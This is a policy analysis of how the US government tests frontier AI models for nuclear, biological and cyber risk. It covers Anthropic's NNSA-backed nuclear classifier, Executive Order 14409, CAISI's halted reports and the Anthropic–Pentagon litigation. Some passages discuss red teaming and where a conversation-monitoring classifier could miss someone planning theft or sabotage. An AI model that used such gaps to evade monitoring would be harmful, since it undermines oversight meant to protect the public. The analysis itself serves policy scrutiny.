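Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the project may be pointless. *Anthropic Has a Plan*, the institute's extract from a WIRED article about nuclear weapons and Claude, reports her view that Anthropic's promise is both a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

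Khlaaf is right that a high detection rate doesn't prove there was a danger to prevent. But her conclusion goes too far, since a capable enough model might work out secrets for itself, as the Nth Country designers did. Someone trying to build a weapon could also use Claude for tasks that don't involve secrets, such as organising published research or finding suppliers.

The classifier could be useful even if Claude's help were worthless, because it might reveal that someone is trying to build a weapon. That benefit depends on what Anthropic does with a confirmed case, which its announcement doesn't explain.

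### Whether other developers have adopted the method

Anthropic hoped that other companies would build similar safeguards with the NNSA and planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

The software may well be easy to copy, since the leading developers already know how to build classifiers. The indicators could be harder to get. Anthropic said it was making "these resources" available but did not say whether they included the NNSA's list, and the agency might want to decide who sees it. Each company would also have to retest the classifier on its own users, who may ask different questions.

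The NNSA is the natural partner for any company that wants to try. According to the Department of Energy's *AI* page, the agency leads testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk for the whole US government. It could give every developer the same list, which would take its experts much less time than a year of red teaming for each one.

Five months after Anthropic's announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) mentioned classifiers only briefly, as one possible safeguard. It linked to Anthropic's post but did not report that any other member had adopted the method. It also described classifiers that "flag keywords", which would be cruder than Anthropic's. A keyword filter would probably have done even worse during the news from the Middle East, because journalists and weapon builders use many of the same words.

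In 2025 the Forum held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The experts focused on the security of civilian nuclear sites, which meant they didn't need classified weapons information. They considered the theft of weapons-usable material and the sabotage of a facility the most serious dangers. They thought AI might help an attacker piece together public information about a site, plan an attack or deceive its staff.

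A classifier based on signs of weapons development could easily miss someone planning theft or sabotage at a nuclear site. A thief might ask about guard rotas, delivery routes or a brand of security camera, and never mention physics. The experts found it difficult to identify nuclear knowledge that would be harmful in isolation from an attack on a site, because most of the relevant questions could also apply to other critical infrastructure. An indicator list for theft or sabotage would therefore be harder to write and would probably produce more false alarms. The Forum also suggested limiting the sensitive public information that models can collect, which wouldn't require detecting a user's intent from a conversation.

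Other members of the Frontier Model Forum may have adopted Anthropic's method without announcing it. The Forum is cautious about publishing its nuclear work because publication could help an attacker or draw attention to the idea, and a company might prefer not to tell its users what it monitors.

The method is of little use to developers of open-weight models. Anthropic can monitor Claude because conversations pass through systems it controls, whereas anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's classifier. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the same distinction and adds that if a developer could stop a model from communicating nuclear secrets, perhaps only its outputs, and not the model itself, would count as Restricted Data.

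If a model could itself be Restricted Data, companies with closed models would have a reason to filter answers beyond preventing misuse, because they could hardly keep selling such a model to the public. But a classifier that only flags suspicious conversations for later review would be a weak defence, because Claude might already have given the answer.

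## What is withheld from the public, and why

Anthropic published its nuclear classifier's test scores but not the NNSA's list of risk indicators that the classifier depends on. Cleared reviewers and developers have good reasons to withhold material like that list. But in 2026 the US government also withheld information that those reasons do not obviously cover, including the terms on which companies submit their models for testing.

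### The case for secrecy

A reviewer who publicly calls a model's answer correct confirms a secret. Until then, the answer is one guess among many, and a weapon builder who relies on it risks wasting years. The Energy Department has a *no-comment policy* for this reason. Federal regulations bar people with access to Restricted Data from confirming whether nuclear information circulating in public is classified or technically accurate. If a disclosure is credible enough, the department may consider declassifying the information.

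If someone posts a chatbot's bomb design online and asks a Livermore physicist whether it would work, the physicist should decline to comment, even if the design is absurd. If officials dismissed the bad designs and refused to discuss only the good ones, a refusal would amount to confirming that a design was good. Similarly, if the NNSA called ten models harmless and said nothing about the eleventh, people would guess why, which is a good argument for withholding even reassuring results.

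The government faced this problem in *United States v. Progressive*. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had worked from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. When the magazine sent the Energy Department a draft to check for accuracy, officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data. The editors refused to cut them, the government sued, and in March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

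The government could not ask for that injunction without revealing that Morland had got something important right. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. By then the lawsuit had made the article famous and given readers a reason to trust it. No appeals court decided whether the government may censor nuclear information that a private person has worked out.

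The same case shows how harmless facts can become secret when someone puts them together. The government's lawyers argued that even if parts of the article were already public, it was dangerous because it explained concepts that nobody had published together. Warren's ruling did not depend on that argument alone, because the article also contained ideas he could not find in the public record. For secrets outside the nuclear category, Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that no item reveals separately and that itself meets the standard for classification.

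An agency testing AI models could accidentally reveal the correct answers to its test questions. Suppose it released the questions in one report and each model's total score in another, with no answers in either. Anyone could put the same questions to the models, compare their answers with the scores, and narrow down which answers must be right.

A list of a model's weak points could also guide misuse. If reviewers reported that a model refused questions about one stage of weapons work but answered questions about another, a hostile user would know where to start. Software companies often fix a flaw before they announce it. A developer can do the same with a model it runs itself, but not with an open-weight model.

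The remaining reason for withholding test questions is that published questions end up in training data. Scale AI kept the questions in its DualChem chemistry test private for this reason, but it still told FedScoop which subjects they covered and that models typically got about half of them right. It also reported that models' willingness to answer did not depend on how a question's risks compared with its benefits. The training-data problem therefore justifies withholding questions, but not overall scores.

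These reasons apply most strongly to nuclear reviews, where correct answers are often secret and publishing a result can confirm them. They also apply to parts of a biological review, such as the questions and any comparison with intelligence. They are much weaker reasons for hiding that a review took place, who ran it or which version of the model they tested. A weapon builder would learn nothing useful from being told that the NNSA tested a particular Claude model in a particular month.

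### Executive Order 14409 and the cyber benchmark

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The agencies also had to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

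Under the order, developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies, and they can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". News reports often wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the partners get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

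The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell the public anything. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which hacking methods the government can and can't detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A developer's own engineers may not learn how their model performed if they lack clearances.

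Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish their criteria and courts or journalists can eventually examine the records. The comparison is fair for the threshold but not for the test problems, because publishing hacking problems could help attackers and would spoil the test, while publishing the standard for a drug trial does not help anyone make a poison. An agency could describe its threshold in general terms without revealing the problems, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for theirs.

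The order's benchmark covers only cyber capability. The order does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and it does not name the Energy Department or the NNSA among the agencies responsible for testing. The NSA could therefore decide not to designate a model even if no one had tested it for nuclear or biological weapons risk.

The cyber review might miss dangers in its own field too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that developers could decline to take part, that officials could define covered models too narrowly, or that the review could be too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could become targets. This is a reason for the government to control the files tightly and to collect no more than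 it needs.

#### Whether later measures added nuclear or biological testing

As of early November 2026, the administration had not announced any extension of the classified benchmark to nuclear or biological weapons. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the energy secretary a part in related work with industry. According to the Congressional Research Service, that work concerns the security of data centres and AI technology. It could include joint testing, but the aim is to protect AI systems, not to find out whether they could help someone build a weapon. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026, Reuters) reports that the tests the administration finished in August measured hacking.

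The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29 mentions biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models in such areas, along with audits and outside evaluations, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The accord commits the companies to police themselves, and the summary describes no government test of their models' knowledge of weapons.

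On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*, an Italian news report, lists biosecurity among the group's subjects. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew whether the new role would include reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

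Any security-cleared review of nuclear or biological risk depends on the separate agreements that developers have made with the NNSA and the Commerce Department.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources said the instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and they named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials who gave it.

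White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not explain why CAISI's reports had to stop. The Journal's sources also described a dispute within the administration, in which some officials thought the order was giving a new group the work that CAISI already did. The pause may therefore have been partly about which agency controlled the testing.

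Concern about misuse is a good reason to remove dangerous details from a report, but it doesn't explain a pause that also covers reports without them. In the same week, Anthropic released Fable 5 and published its own biological findings for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the public could no longer expect CAISI's account of the same risks.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House on June 30 to let CAISI publish again. His letter, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), based the request on competition. CAISI had reported security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them, and Budd wrote that open findings also helped other researchers build better tests. He supported the order's aims and the NSA's involvement, and asked for publication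 only "to the extent possible". The administration could have met that request without releasing anything classified.

Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. In their tests, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), quoted the assessment in an August letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

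Khanna complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing a different kind of result, on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though Trump's AI Action Plan had called for publishing such evaluations where appropriate. He also asked why CAISI had been blocked from publishing its assessments and why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. If it did remove them, outsiders lost information about how the testing works as well as about its results.

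The Kimi K3 assessment also shows that officials considered some weaknesses safe enough to publish. Publishing carried less risk in this case because anyone could download the model and discover the same thing. They may also have wanted to discourage businesses from using a Chinese product. The exception suggests that the pause mainly affected reports on American models, though the administration has not said so.

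#### Access for British testers

The White House also tried to delay testing by UK AISI. *ΗΠΑ*, an article on the Greek news site enikos.gr, repeats a Politico report that Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners abroad.

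Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more organisations at home and abroad. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so it had not lost access to every leading model. The American request is a reasonable precaution if it causes only a short delay, but a long delay would deprive the public of a second government's findings when CAISI had largely stopped publishing its own.

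### The confidential framework

The White House said at the start of August that the voluntary framework required by the order was ready. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). A White House official told Reuters only that Trump's team would discuss the tests with companies, and gave no details of the measures the government would use or how it would report results.

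Neither the government nor a company has to publish the result of a review or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention in September that the company had submitted Astra for review, and called the process "productive". Outsiders might not otherwise have known that the government had reviewed the model, and they still learned nothing about the result.

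The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper of the group told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law. Its request is narrower than one for test results, and the reasons for keeping weapons information secret do not seem to apply to it.

On September 1, the non-profit group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Allen (2026) sets out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. He supports rigorous safety testing but argues that the administration is using a secret process to decide which companies can release their products and which customers get early access. Officials could more easily reward or punish a company if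 the criteria are secret.

Allen attributes more power to the government than the order does, since the order forbids a licensing requirement. But the Congressional Research Service refers to the administration requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows this has reason to take a voluntary request seriously, which makes keeping the criteria secret harder to defend.

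The administration's initial defence was that national security tests could contain classified information. A spokesperson added that some material was unclassified, but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. TecnoAndroid's report on the lawsuit, *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, describes the cyber benchmark as classified and the framework itself as unclassified.

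#### What the government refused to release

In September, Protect Democracy agreed to narrow its request to the framework's text, the list of trusted partners, the legal basis for the framework, and the terms given to companies in GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. On October 30, Cairncross's office replied on behalf of all four defendants and withheld everything it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described the reply as a refusal despite the September agreement.

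The office found 30 records totalling 60 pages, and it had to list them and give its reasons for withholding each one. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI disputes, goes through that list.

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged internal or legal advice |
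| Draft executive order on AI security, cited as covering the legal basis | 7 | May 24 | Privileged internal or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

No record in the list sets out GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation.

The national security ground covers information that the government has properly classified, and officials said disclosure could cause "grave damage". This is hard to reconcile with the September report that the framework was not classified. Perhaps only part of the document is secret, or officials classified it later, which Executive Order 13526 allows even after someone has requested a record, if senior officials take part in the decision. The government said it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release, so the public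 can't read any passages that aren't secret.

The other grounds vary in strength. Officials said they had compiled the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which is a plausible reason to withhold the names but not the framework's rules. The privilege for internal deliberations normally protects advice that officials give before a decision, not a finished policy, though the separate privilege for presidential communications can cover finished documents. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims when it published its account on November 6.

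By June 25, about five weeks before the date on the finished framework, officials were sending developers the names of partners cleared for early access to a covered model. So they had apparently begun treating at least one model as covered while they were still writing the rules.

A request for the NNSA's findings on Claude would probably meet even firmer resistance. The Atomic Energy Act separately protects Restricted Data, and agencies can cite that protection to refuse a request. It would not automatically cover the date of a test or the name of the model.

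### Publication by November 2026

By early November, CAISI, now CAISSI, had not resumed regular publication of its evaluations. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, November 8, 2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

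Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials would soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said officials should explain such important decisions in public. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether officials had softened a finding without seeing the original. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

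The centre still contributes to some publications. On October 16, it issued advice with the NSA and CISA on what to do when AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices, such as limiting what agents can access and preparing to shut them down quickly. Neither this advice nor DualChem, which Scale released the same month, replaces the centre's own findings on particular American models.

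The Journal's sources said in June that the pause would last while agencies carried out the order. The framework was ready by August, but the centre still wasn't publishing its research three months later. Either the administration considers the work unfinished or it has other reasons it has not given.

### What an outsider can find out

Most public information about the US government's nuclear and biological reviews comes from developers' announcements and system cards. For the cyber benchmark, the executive order at least names the agencies responsible.

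| An outsider's question | Nuclear review | Biological review | Cyber review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it take place? | Yes for the 2024 pilot, but Anthropic has named no later model that the NNSA tested | Sometimes: Anthropic credited CAISI for Claude Opus 4.6, but named no government tester of biology for Mythos 5 | Only if someone discloses it, as Altman did for GPT-6 Astra |
| Who did it? | NNSA staff, with no number or specialities given | CAISI where a developer credits it, but not whether cleared staff took part | The responsible agencies are public, but not the people who tested a given model |
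| Which model version? | Claude 3 Sonnet, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned, but not whether safeguards were on | The model's name, but usually not the snapshot the government tested | The name if the company gives it, but not the snapshot |
| What method? | Red teaming, without the questions or scoring | Developers describe their own tests in detail, but say little about the government's | A classified benchmark |
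| What threshold? | None published | The developer's own, such as CB-2 or Critical | Secret, with the NSA's director deciding which models cross it |
| What result? | None published | The developer's determination, without a separate government finding | None published under the framework, though CAISI and UK AISI released findings on Kimi K3 |

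## What an outsider can conclude from an unpublished review

The NNSA has not published a threshold or a result for its reviews of Claude, so outsiders who hear that the government has checked a model have to decide how much that should reassure them. This depends partly on the quality of the review, which they can't see, and partly on the habits and interests of the people who announce it.

### The claims behind a determination

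Michael Kane, an expert on educational testing, argued that people should ask whether a particular conclusion follows from a test, rather than whether the test is valid in general. A driving examiner who passes a learner after a 40-minute drive is concluding that the learner will drive safely. The examiner is assuming that the marking was fair, that the route included the usual hazards and that a good test drive predicts safe driving. Kane's method is to write out every claim needed to get from the test answers to the decision, then look for evidence for each one.

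A weapons determination depends on four such claims:

- Reviewers scored the model's answers correctly.
- Their questions represent the whole field.
- Performance on the test predicts how much the model would help in the real world.
- The result justifies what the developer or government decides to do.

If one of these is false, strong evidence for the others can't save the determination.

A clearance helps most with scoring, because it gives nuclear reviewers an answer key that other evaluators lack, but it doesn't guarantee good scoring. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on this kind of testing, lists other evidence testers should have, such as how the raters were chosen and trained and whether anyone tried out the scoring options. Outsiders have none of this evidence for the NNSA's reviews.

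A different classified exercise shows how much can depend on the scoring rule. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said, citing the head of the NSA, that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but couldn't necessarily have exploited them in that time. Both accounts could describe the same result if Warner counted finding a flaw as a break-in. Without the scoring rule, the public can't tell which description is fairer.

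Clearance has mixed effects on how well the questions represent the field. Cleared reviewers can ask about steps that open tests have to leave out. But with few qualified people and slow classified systems, they may ask fewer questions than a commercial evaluator would, and repeat them on fewer models. The primer's evidence that questions represent the field includes a plan of the subject, a large enough sample and agreement between raters. An agency could publish some of that evidence without revealing any questions.

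The review also has to cover the right models. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that the NNSA had been red teaming "successive Claude models" in its own secure cloud and sending the company feedback. Her statement, from an article on the nuclear classifier excerpted by the news aggregator Briefly, suggests that testing continued well beyond the 2024 pilot. But she did not name the models, and her statement predates everything Anthropic released in 2026.

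It is hard for anyone to predict how much an AI model would help someone build a weapon in practice. Cleared reviewers have some advantage, since they may know where past weapons programmes failed. But nobody can run a realistic trial of building a nuclear weapon from start to finish, and a question-and-answer session in a secure room is very different from years of work with scarce materials. The same WIRED article points out that North Korea got the bomb without a chatbot. That is good evidence that a determined state doesn't need one, but it doesn't show how much time or money one would have saved.

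In biology, outsiders can judge this claim nearly as well as cleared reviewers, because they can read open studies such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. In that trial, models that outscored experts on written tests gave beginners little measurable help. A cleared reviewer who has only a list of well-answered questions likewise couldn't tell from it how much a model would help in practice.

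Judging whether a result justifies a decision mostly doesn't require secret information. Intelligence on likely attackers can help, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what the safeguards are worth. Outsiders can examine that reasoning when both the threshold and the result are public, as they are for Anthropic's CB-2 findings but not for the NNSA's reviews.

| Claim | What a clearance adds | What an outsider can check |
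|---|---|---|
| Reviewers scored the answers correctly | A great deal for nuclear weapons, less for biology | Almost nothing for secret answers |
| The questions represent the field | Access to secret subjects, at the cost of fewer testers and repeats | The number of questions and their broad subjects, if published |
| Test performance predicts real-world help | Some knowledge of why earlier programmes failed | Open trials in biology, very little for nuclear weapons |
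| The result justifies the decision | Intelligence on likely attackers | The reasoning, if the threshold and result are public |

Prediction is probably the weakest of the four claims once cleared reviewers have dealt with scoring. Their nuclear determination can therefore be much better than an uncleared evaluator's and still be uncertain.

### How much an announcement should change someone's mind

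A short calculation shows how much an outsider can learn from different announcements. All its numbers are invented, because nobody outside the government knows the real ones.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model gives serious uplift, and that a cleared review detects serious uplift in 80% of the models that give it and raises a false alarm on 10% of those that don't. These two rates account for all errors in scoring, sampling and prediction.

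Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would give serious uplift and 900 would not. The review would flag 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the harmless ones. It would clear the other 20 dangerous models and 810 harmless ones. If the government publishes a clear result, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to:

20 ÷ (20 + 810) ≈ 2.4%

That is much lower than 10%, but it depends on the review being good. If reviewers were poor at getting the model's best answers and detected only 40% of dangerous models, 60 of the 100 dangerous models would pass, and a clear result would lower the chance only to about 6.9%. An outsider who started at 40% rather than 10% would still be at about 13% after a clear result from the better review.

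Now suppose the government says only that it reviewed the model, and says so whatever the result. The statement then applies to all 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous, so the chance that the model is dangerous stays at 10%, even though the statement may sound reassuring.

Someone trying to judge Claude Mythos 5.1 is in a similar position. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic gave American testing bodies access to that model but not UK AISI. It also repeats what a US official told Politico about the request to delay British testing: "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If American officials do test every leading model, their testing of a particular one is no evidence either way. If they tested only models that worried them, news of a review should make an outsider slightly more concerned.

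#### What silence means

Outsiders can learn something from an unpublished review only if they know how the government handles favorable results. If it publishes every favorable result and withholds every worrying one, an unpublished review means the model was flagged. Of the 170 flagged models, 80 are dangerous, so the chance that the model is dangerous rises to about 47%. The model is still slightly more likely to be harmless, because far more of the models reviewed were harmless than dangerous.

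If the government also withholds half the clear results as classified, the unpublished reviews cover 415 cleared models as well as the 170 flagged ones. Of these 585 models, 90 are dangerous, so the chance that a model with an unpublished review is dangerous rises only to about 15%. The table shows the result for other publication practices, using the same invented detection and false-alarm rates.

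| Share of clear results published | Chance of serious uplift, given silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 10% | 11% |
| None | 10% |

If a government routinely withholds even a few reviews, whatever they found, its silence about any one review is much less alarming. A no-comment policy is meant to have this effect, but it also prevents the public from treating silence as a warning.

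Unreviewed models have the same effect. If the government published every clear result but reviewed only half the models, chosen at random, the chance given silence would again be about 15%. Since neither the government nor the developer has to disclose a review, silence about an American model should barely change anyone's estimate.

### The government as customer and promoter

The calculation assumes that officials report what the reviewers find. But those officials work for a government that has other interests in AI companies, some of which give it a reason to prefer a reassuring answer.

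The government is a large customer of AI developers. Salem reported that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each. According to Axios, staff at the Department of Health and Human Services could also query Claude, and the government's personnel office was piloting it.

The NNSA uses AI in its own work. In June 2026, it announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle developed with AI, powerful computers and 3D printing (NNSA, 2026). The agency said these tools had greatly shortened the time from design to flight testing and lowered the cost. Anthropic has a partnership with the Energy Department under the Genesis Mission, and suggests that Claude could draw on 50 years of the department's research. These projects could make senior officials reluctant to damage relations with a supplier, even if the people who test for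 weapons risk are not involved in them.

The administration also promotes the industry. CBS News reported that the White House was pressing ahead with advanced AI because of a prevailing belief that the United States must dominate the field and outpace China. President Trump called off the first signing of his June executive order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an earlier version of the order gave officials 90 days to review a model. David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March, reportedly dropped his opposition once the limit was reduced to 30 days.

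The Brennan Center adds that some developers made large donations to Trump or to projects linked to him while they lobbied for exemptions from regulation. This shows that people outside the testing agencies could influence how much time testers have, and a shorter review is likely to miss more, but none of it is evidence that anyone changed a finding.

Using the same invented numbers, suppose officials under pressure announced half the flagged models as clear. The cleared group would then include 60 dangerous models out of 915, so a clear result would lower the chance that a model is dangerous to about 6.6% instead of 2.4%. A clear result would still be some evidence of safety, but an outsider who trusted it fully would underestimate the danger by more than half.

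### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's case also shows the opposite problem, that the government may have reasons to make a company's model look dangerous. The dispute began over a Pentagon contract in which Anthropic set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. According to a Washington Post report that Salem summarised, one argument was about whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

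Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a national security risk on February 27, 2026, the same day Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that companies doing business with the military could no longer do business with Anthropic. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI said it would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

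#### The June directive

The next confrontation was about two models Anthropic had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, directed the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. The Brennan Center says the bureau apparently acted on a tip from another company, which warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws.

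AP reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply with the directive. The company told PBS that the national security concerns were unspecified, but it evidently knew enough to argue that they did not justify the government's steps. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the administration to lift the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

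The restrictions were gone by June 30, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. They had lasted less than three weeks. An outsider could explain their quick removal in several ways. Anthropic may have fixed a real weakness, officials may have concluded that the tip was exaggerated, or the two sides may have reached a political settlement. Some observers wondered whether the earlier feud had influenced the directive, but the administration's allies denied that it had.

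The directive concerned hacking, so it isn't evidence of what Claude knows about weapons. It is relevant to cleared review because the Commerce Department also houses CAISI, which negotiates testing agreements with developers. A company that hands over an unreleased model might worry that another part of the department will use the findings to block the model. The company could then be less open with testers about the model's weaknesses, which would make the review worse.

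The conflict of interest is more direct in the classified cyber reviews under the June executive order. The NSA, whose director decides which models the order covers, belongs to the Defense Department, which had blacklisted Anthropic. Hickok argues that this lets the administration pick winners and losers. The NNSA belongs to the Energy Department and was not a party to the contract dispute, so it has less reason to be hostile. But it still answers to the president, and the Energy Department began reviewing its Anthropic contracts after his February order.

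#### How the courts ruled

The government had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, so the company brought two cases. It won the first in August. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and was not based on a credible threat. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that the judge barred the administration from enforcing rules meant to cut the company off from the federal government.

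Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Pentagon therefore did not have to show in Washington that Anthropic meant harm.

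The majority found that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions and did not dispute the California court's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

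That outcome was not yet final in late November. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and that the administration opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed earlier rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

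Neither court examined whether Claude could help someone build a weapon. But the California judge found that officials had used national security as a cover for punishing a company, and no outsider can now rule out the same motive behind a secret finding about that company. The Washington ruling leaves officials a lot of room to act on what they fear a model might do.

The two kinds of pressure work in opposite directions, so a finding is more convincing when it goes against the interests of the people announcing it. A published all-clear for Claude in the spring of 2026, at the height of the dispute, would have been strong evidence, as would a warning about a model from a company on good terms with the Pentagon. A warning about Claude that spring, without any supporting detail, would have deserved more doubt.

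### Why a weapons agency may look hard for danger

Weapons specialists have their own strong reasons to find a real danger. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Security* page describes the department's mission as maintaining the American deterrent and preventing proliferation, and a chatbot that helped another country or a terrorist group build a bomb would undermine both. Reviewers who cleared such a model would be responsible for one of the worst mistakes their agency could make. They would gain little from approving a chatbot, even if their colleagues found it useful for writing code.

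Government reviewers have professional reasons to be careful. Many have spent their careers protecting the secrets they are testing for, and if a model gives away Restricted Data, their own system has failed as much as the developer's. They also have an incentive to find problems, because a red teamer who finds nothing has little to show for the work.

If anything, these incentives might make reviewers too cautious. In that case, a clear result would be very reassuring, but a warning would need more support. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cautious agency detects 95% of dangerous models but also flags 30% of harmless ones. A clear result would lower the chance of serious uplift from 10% to about 0.8%, compared with 2.4% in the original example. A warning would raise it only to 26%, compared with 47%.

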